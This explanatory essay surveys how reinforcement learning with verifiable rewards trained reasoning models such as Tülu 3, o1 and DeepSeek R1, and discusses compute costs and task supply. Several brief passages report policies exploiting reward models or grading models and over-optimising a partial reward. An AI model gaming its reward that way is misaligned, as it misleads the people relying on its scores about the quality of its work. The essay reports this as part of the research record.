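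*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained models on a single problem. Performance improved in every subject area of MATH500, a 500-problem test, whichever area the training problem came from. Almost every problem the researchers tried improved performance by at least 30%. The exceptions were so hard that the model seldom earned a reward. Part of the improvement came from fixing the format of the model's answers, and formatting accounted for a similar share of the improvement from training on the full set of problems. Training on one problem therefore brought out abilities that the model largely had already, much as LIMA's 30 sample conversations did.

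A problem is no use for training if the model always or never solves it, because all the rewards are then equal and every advantage is zero. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the number of problems with only correct solutions kept growing during training, leaving fewer problems in each batch to learn from. The system therefore samples extra problems and discards those that the model always or never solves. With this change, it reached the same performance in fewer training steps.

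Those discarded samples still cost computing time. If the model solves a problem with probability p, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure:

1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

This is 3 attempts when p is 50%, about 10 when p is 10% and about 100 when p is 1%. The paper points out that published step counts usually leave out the discarded sampling, so the real number of sampling steps can be about five times as high.

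*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that discarding problems also strengthens the push away from incorrect solutions to hard problems much more than the push towards correct ones. When the model rarely solves a problem, most incorrect solutions belong to groups with no success, where their advantage is zero. Removing those groups raises the average penalty for the incorrect solutions that remain. Correct solutions to hard problems nearly always share a group with failures, so their average advantage hardly changes. The model then learns mostly to avoid particular wrong solutions, which is an inefficient way to find right ones.

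### Tülu 3 adds a final stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Other researchers had been rewarding language models for correct answers since 2022. According to Lambert, those projects either did not reach the scale of later reasoning models or improved mathematics or code while weakening other abilities.

The team at the Allen Institute for AI trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT and DPO before adding verifiable rewards. For this stage, they used about 30,000 prompts. Some were problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and others combined an ordinary instruction with a requirement that a program could test, such as a length limit. The team used PPO, with a value function that started from a reward model's parameters. The table shows scores before and after this stage.

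| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3, 87.6 | 93.5, 93.5 | 94.2, 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0, 43.7 | 62.3, 63.0 | 59.9, 67.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.1, 82.4 | 82.6, 83.2 | 85.0, 86.0 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4, 64.8 | 75.9, 76.0 | 79.6, 80.7 |

These are small gains apart from the largest model's 7.4 points on MATH, and about half of those made up for a loss during DPO, which had lowered its score from 63.4 to 59.9. (The largest model also took a slightly different set of tests.)

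Adding a reward model's scores to the program's reward made the results worse on GSM8K and noisier overall. But over-optimisation still occurred when the program alone set the reward. With a weaker KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all tests usually fell. Some versions of the small model reached 89.4 on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. A checkable reward can be exact and still measure only part of what people want. For example, a program that counts paragraphs doesn't check whether they answer the question.

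### Longer reasoning with o1

Two months before *Tülu 3*, OpenAI released o1-preview and published much larger gains. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems (9% in the post's results table). o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts.

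OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy kept rising with more training and, separately, with more computing time per answer. With RLHF, by contrast, Hou and colleagues saw test scores level off while the reward continued to rise.

OpenAI did not say what it rewarded when training o1. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought the training included human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. It is therefore unclear from OpenAI's post how much human work o1 needed.

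People strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

### DeepSeek leaves out the demonstrations

In January 2025, DeepSeek described its method in far more detail. It trained a model called R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT. A program rewarded correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics, programming and logic. A second reward, with equal weight, went to solutions that put the reasoning and the final answer in separately marked sections.

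Each training step used 32 questions with 16 solutions to each. Over 10,400 steps, this made about 5.3 million solutions, roughly 20 times as many answers as InstructGPT's policy produced. It would not have been feasible for people to mark that many solutions, some of which were tens of thousands of tokens long.

On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 attempts. As training went on, the solutions became longer and included more checking and more changes of approach, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format.

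DeepSeek constrained the policy much less than OpenAI had with InstructGPT. Its KL multiplier was 0.001, and it replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Letting a policy drift this far would be risky with a reward model, but an answer key is just as accurate for unfamiliar text. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute.

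*DeepSeek-R1* argues more broadly that human-written reasoning is hard to collect in large amounts, that it carries people's biases, and that a model that imitates it may never find better methods that people don't use. The paper adds that written solutions tend to leave out reflection and checking. This last objection seems the most convincing, because a textbook proof contains no dead ends, so a model that imitates it gets no practice in noticing an error and starting again.

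R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to reason well without such demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that demonstrations would have held the model back, and Ding and colleagues got their best mathematics results from SFT followed by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's base model had also already learned from human reasoning. DeepSeek says the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. Training on this data enabled the base model to produce enough plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites work by Morris and colleagues that also suggests this kind of training mostly activates abilities the base model already has.

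### Why R1 went back to SFT and preferences

R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it did less well at writing and general questions. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek went through four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable solutions. Most of the content came from R1-Zero. Annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a conversational style, a model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.
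2. It ran reinforcement learning again with programs as judges, adding a reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.
3. It fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning examples that the model had written and that had passed a check for correctness. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation, and many came from the data for an earlier assistant, DeepSeek-V3.
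4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, with programs judging the reasoning tasks and reward models judging helpfulness and safety.

The table follows the model through these stages. AlpacaEval uses a model to judge answers to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After the first SFT | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
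| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After the second SFT | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after the final stage | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

SFT improved instruction following the most, while the final stage brought the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks had little effect on either. R1 never matched R1-Zero on science questions, and it scored 78.8 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with R1-Zero's 88.1. This fits DeepSeek's suspicion that making the reasoning more human reduces ability somewhat, though R1 did better on programming and most other tests.

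When DeepSeek returned to preference training, it used a model instead of people to compare answers. DeepSeek-V3 compared each of the 66,000 pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. It also used the prompt format of Arena-Hard, a test on which R1's score then rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the final stage. Some of that rise may be due to the similarity between the reward and the test.

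Training for too long against learned rewards could still lead the policy to exploit their errors, so DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

### Where the computing went

In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, says that until recently most language models used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. It gives no source for this figure, but the order of magnitude is plausible, since OpenAI's numbers for InstructGPT give a ratio of about 56.

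According to Epoch, the methods behind reasoning models made tripling the computing for post-training at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining, starting around September 2024. For a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling the pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add $4 million.

Epoch estimates that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training. Epoch says the tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data and depends on the test. The costs exclude the experiments needed to develop the methods.

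Epoch cites an estimate that the computing used for post-training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that began with a hundredth of pretraining's computing would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it would then take as much computing as tripling pretraining.

Epoch's comparison shows that developers began to get more from post-training, but it doesn't explain why. One likely reason is a more reliable reward, since Hou and colleagues had gained little from using more computing with a learned reward. Another is better base models, since Lambert reports that this kind of training seems to have become practical only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. Both may have been necessary, because a model that never solves a problem learns nothing useful from an accurate check of its answers.

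### One bit at the end of a long answer

More computing may still produce less learning than it did in pretraining. Toby Ord argues this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford. He measures learning in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

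Pretraining provides the correct next token at every position. Ord estimates that each token gives the model at most 16 bits of information at the start of training and about 3 bits for most of it, because the model can by then predict much of the text. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for the whole answer. If the answer is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a task that takes a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less.

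One bit is also the maximum, and the model gets it only when it succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate it gets 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. By this measure, the accuracy reward gave R1-Zero at most 5.3 million bits over its whole training, which is less than a megabyte.

A person's choice between two answers also carries at most one bit of information. Comparing two 284-token answers, the average length for Llama 3, therefore yields up to one bit per 568 tokens. That is more per token than the reward for a long chain of reasoning provides, but each bit takes a person's time. Verifiable rewards use a lot of computing to save human labour, which makes sense when labour is scarcer.

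Ord warns against relying too heavily on these figures. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and in pretraining a model may learn far less. Partial credit could provide more than one bit per answer. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a solution worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless web comment. If the base model already has several ways to approach a problem, a few bits may be enough to teach it which works best.

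Ord suggests that reinforcement learning has nevertheless worked so well because it produces deep skill in the areas developers choose to train, with much less improvement elsewhere. The evidence that improvement is so limited elsewhere is mixed. R1-Zero reasoned well but followed instructions poorly. But o1 improved on GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, and Chu and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning handled changed rules better than models trained with SFT.

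### What people still supply

Programs replaced people in marking answers, but people still wrote most of the problems. DeepSeek's data for R1 included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Exam boards, contest organisers and programmers had written many of these for their own purposes, while software generated some of the logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check.

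Turning existing problems into good training data takes further work. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) collected more than a million problems with images, mostly in mathematics, from public sources and school materials, and selected the difficult ones. It also removed the options from multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess among them, and had the model produce the answer itself.

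Checking code automatically requires tests as well as a problem. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two contest websites that did not publish their tests, and had a model write code to generate tests. It then checked these tests using people's old submissions. A test was faulty if a correct submission failed it, and useful if an incorrect one did. DeepSeek did not pay for the submissions, but it could not have done this check without them.

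When no exact check exists, an expert can write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, and a model can grade answers against it. Suppose an expert who earns $100 an hour spends four hours on a legal problem and its rubric. The same $400 would pay for 16 expert comparisons at $25 each. But if training makes 20 passes over the problem with 16 answers each time, the model can use the rubric to grade 320 answers for $1.25 each, plus the cost of running the model. However, a policy may learn to exploit the grading model's mistakes.

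For tasks with many steps, developers build training environments in which the model takes actions and a program checks the result. An environment might be a copy of a software project or an imitation online shop.

SFT and preference training remain part of most recipes. Lambert, who surveyed reasoning models up to December 2025, says they still use large amounts of RLHF alongside much more training with verifiable rewards. SFT now often means imitating another reasoning model's solutions. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from December 2025, had only SFT, while Mistral's Magistral used only reinforcement learning. Amazon's *Rufus-Air* used all three methods in 2026 without commissioning any new human labels. In the same year, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, which remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks.

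### Whether tasks are the new bottleneck

If programs can check the answers, the supply of good tasks may become the main limit. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. Epoch AI says that good post-training data takes time to design and collect, and that the supply of training environments could limit further growth. Laboratories are also spending more on experts, which suggests that good tasks are hard to produce.

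This view fits advanced work better than school mathematics. Developers already have millions of exam and contest problems, and the experiments with a single problem suggest that some skills need very few. But as a model gets stronger, it solves more of the existing problems on every attempt, and those problems then provide no signal. Someone has to write harder problems to replace them and establish the right answers, and fewer people can do that as the model improves.

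Slow or unreliable checks can limit reinforcement learning, as can a shortage of tasks. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the tests took too long, a problem that more bugs to fix would not have solved. R1 improved only slightly on DeepSeek-V3 in that area. For writing and other work without a reliable check, DeepSeek used human annotation to create training examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.
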